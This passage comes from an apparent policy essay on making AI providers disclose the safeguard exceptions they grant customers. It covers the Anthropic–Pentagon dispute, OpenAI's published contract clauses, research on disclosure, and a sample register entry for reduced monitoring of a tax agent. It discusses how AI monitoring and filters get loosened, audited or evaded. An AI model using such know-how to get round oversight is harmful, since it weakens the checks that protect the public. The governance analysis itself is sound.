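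The government also had a conflict of interest. Pentagon rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess a supplier's risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating Anthropic's contract. The day after the designation became final, Michael emailed Anthropic to say the two sides were very close to a deal.

Part of the Pentagon's stated complaint was that Anthropic had become hostile "through the press". A provider that chooses to publish the terms a government wants may look as if it is campaigning against its customer. This is an argument for making disclosure compulsory, since the provider would then just be filing a form the law requires. Outsiders now often have to sue for such records, as The Intercept did to obtain the military contracts with four AI companies that Biddle (2026) reports on in *AI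 Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

### What OpenAI disclosed about its own deal

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order and described it the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes several clauses, which is much more than providers usually disclose about one customer.

The contract allows use of the model for "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had resisted, but with limits. The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. On March 2 OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement.

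Because OpenAI published the wording, readers can see a weakness in the weapons clause. It bars the models only from what existing rules already reserve for humans, so it adds little if those rules permit a weapon. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so a later change wouldn't loosen it. It also says that it runs the models in the cloud, whereas fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device, and that it keeps its own filters and involves staff with security clearances.

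If this works as described, OpenAI has a safeguard that Anthropic lacked, because it can check for itself whether the Pentagon respects the limits. But OpenAI chose which clauses to quote, and the public can't inspect the filters. OpenAI also claims that the deal has more guardrails than any earlier one, "including Anthropic's". Companies that disclose voluntarily tend to choose facts that make them look better than their competitors. A standard form would at least make them all answer the same questions.

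### Whether disclosure makes checkers more careful

The best-known warning about disclosure comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a 2005 paper by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore. In their experiment, students guessed the value of coins in a jar they saw briefly from a distance, and advisers who could examine the jar up close suggested a value. The students earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was high. Some of the students whose advisers gained from high guesses were told how their adviser was paid.

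| Adviser's pay | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards accurate guesses | About $16 | About $14 |
| Rewards high guesses, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| Rewards high guesses, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6, compared with $3 for those who didn't know. But advisers exaggerated by $4 more when the conflict was disclosed, so disclosure left the guessers worse off. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had warned people, and that some did so to offset the discount they expected.

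A provider might likewise treat a published clause about exceptions as permission to grant more of them. But the result may not fully apply to providers, because the advisers were students who faced no audit, lawsuit or loss of reputation and couldn't avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict, and more of them avoided it when they would have to disclose it. A provider can also refuse an exception, so the second experiment is probably the closer parallel.

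The guessers also didn't know how much to discount. Experts should do better, and American regulators tried giving information to the best-qualified readers they could find, rival rating agencies. The same SEC rule that limits a rating agency's dependence on one client requires issuers of mortgage securities and similar products to share the data they give their chosen agency with any rival that asks. The SEC hoped rivals would publish their own ratings and expose inflated ones.

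Rivals have published very few ratings this way since the rule took effect in 2010. Nobody pays for an unrequested rating, and an agency has reason not to criticize an issuer whose business it may want next year. The rule also requires an agency that looks at ten or more deals in a year to rate at least a tenth of them, which discourages casual checking. Access to data therefore achieves little if nobody has a reason to use it. An open register of AI exceptions could have the same problem if the experts most likely to read it were competing providers that grant similar exceptions.

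Disclosing audit fees had a somewhat larger effect. Since 2001, listed American companies have had to publish what they pay their auditors for audits and for other services. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that share prices fell slightly when companies revealed large payments for other services. Jaime Schmidt (2012) found that when a company later had to correct its accounts, such payments made lawsuits against the auditor more likely. This raises L in the formula. Companies also bought less consulting from their auditors in the few years after disclosure began, but Sarbanes-Oxley banned much of it at about the same time, so disclosure doesn't explain the whole decline.

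The Indian rating agencies favored clients that bought other services from them, even though the agencies had to disclose that income. Baghai and Becker used the disclosures to discover the bias, but only years later.

Listed American companies that change auditors must file a report within four business days, and the old auditor must state whether it agrees with the report. Companies can comply without explaining much. They seldom report a disagreement and often give no reason for the change. Burks and Stevens's *Opaque Auditor Dismissal Disclosures* suggests that investors can learn more from the timing of a dismissal than from the company's explanation. A register of exceptions should therefore include precise dates, such as when the customer asked for the exception and when its contract came up for renewal.

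Naming the person responsible has had mixed results. Carcello and Li (2013) found that British audits improved and became more expensive after partners had to sign them in their own names. Cunningham and colleagues (2019) found no clear improvement after American audit firms had to disclose the partner's name. American partners already faced inspections, so naming them may have added little. The British result is somewhat more relevant to AI companies, whose approvers face almost no outside scrutiny.

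### A register entry for the manufacturing group

These results favor sending detailed entries to an auditor whose job is to check them, and publishing a shorter version. Suppose the manufacturing group asks its provider to stop the tax agent from questioning its work. The provider refuses the general request but grants a narrower one. It could record the change like this:

| Field | Auditor's copy | Public copy |
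|---|---|---|
| Customer | The group's name and its $15 million annual spending | Large manufacturer |
| Safeguard changed | The agent no longer asks for evidence of services between subsidiaries when a charge is below €100,000 | Fewer questions about small internal charges |
| Reason | The agent questioned 400 charges a month; a reviewer checked 50 and found evidence for all of them | Frequent false alarms |
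| Approver | A named reviewer outside sales | Job title |
| Remaining monitoring | A reviewer still sees backdated documents and any subsidiary that bills over €1 million a year | Monitoring continues, with human review |
| Dates | Requested March 3, approved March 24, expires September 24; contract renewal due April 1 | Expires after six months |

The €40 million invoice would still trigger the agent's questions. If the group split it into just over 400 smaller invoices, the €1 million limit would catch them. The approver might not have thought of that limit if they hadn't had to fill in a line about remaining monitoring. The dates also show that the provider agreed a week before the contract came up for renewal. That may be a coincidence, but an auditor should ask about it.

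The expiry date prevents an old exception from staying in place after people have forgotten why it was granted. If the group wants to renew the exception in September, someone has to look at its charges again.

A register also needs a rule about what to include. Recording every Azure customer that adjusts a filter's sensitivity would make the important entries hard to find. A workable rule would cover any change that ordinary customers can't make for themselves, including contract terms, special training, reduced monitoring and standing instructions to reviewers. A provider could avoid the rule by letting everyone use the looser setting, but then the change would at least be public.

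The obvious way to cheat is to leave an entry out of the register. An auditor could detect this for settings stored in software by running a program that lists every account with nonstandard safeguards and comparing the list with the register. This check would be inexpensive and wouldn't reveal any customer's prompts, but it would miss an informal understanding that reviewers should be lenient with a certain client. Planted cases or a reviewer's complaint would be more likely to expose that.

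A complete register could reduce the penalty needed to deter leniency towards the manufacturing group. If an auditor reviews one entry in five and recognizes every unjustified entry it reviews, the penalty falls from the earlier $225 million to about $11 million. In practice the auditor will miss some, especially in tax law, so the penalty would have to be higher than that.

The auditor could also look for patterns in which customers' requests are approved. Suppose customers that spend over $10 million a year get 80% of their requests approved and smaller ones get 50%. This wouldn't prove favoritism, because large customers may have better controls and more specialists. The auditor could then compare requests for the same change from customers with similar controls. If the gap remained, the provider would need to explain it.

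### Secrets, attackers and good reasons for exceptions

Governments can hardly argue that the general terms must always be secret, since OpenAI published clauses from a contract for classified systems within a day and Anthropic described its intelligence exceptions in a public announcement. Governments will still object that disclosure endangers national security, and some details should stay secret, such as which unit uses a model and for what operation. Assessors with security clearances could read the full entries, and the public copy could list the safeguards changed and the number of agencies involved.

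The register may not cover military customers. Constantin notes that the EU's AI Act excludes defense, so a register created under it would omit the kind of exception that caused the Pentagon dispute. An American law could include the Pentagon, but the Pentagon would presumably lobby against it.

Businesses worry instead that disclosure could reveal their plans. If a provider reports that it loosened biology filters for a drug company, rivals might work out what the company is researching. Leaving out its name won't help if only two companies fit the description. The provider could combine small groups of customers, as statistical agencies do to protect people in a census, until each group contains at least ten. It could also publish the figures a few months late, while still showing the auditor each entry.

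The risk from attackers is more serious, because criminals could use a list of accounts that can ask about dangerous viruses without a filter to choose whose passwords to steal. Even the auditor's copy is dangerous, so it should stay on a well-protected system, preferably the provider's own, where the auditor can read it but not take it away. An exact public description of a changed filter could also help people get around it, so a general one is enough for the public, such as "looser biology filter for accredited vaccine laboratories".

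The paperwork could also discourage sensible exceptions. A CDC scientist who needs an answer during an outbreak shouldn't have to wait three weeks for approval. In urgent cases, the provider could immediately grant an exception that lasts a week or so, record it the same day and have someone review it afterwards. If verified researchers all get identical terms, a single entry could cover the whole program, as long as the auditor can see who belongs to it.

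Publication might even lead to more exceptions, because other customers would learn what they could ask for. Something similar may have happened with executive pay. Alexandre Mas found that the 1934 American law that made companies publish their chief executives' pay didn't reduce it, and that if anything pay rose afterwards. If a large hospital's exception became public, a small hospital with the same need could ask for it too, which would be fairer than the present arrangement. But a bank that wanted its fraud checks loosened could also cite a competitor's exception, and its account manager could use that argument with the reviewer.
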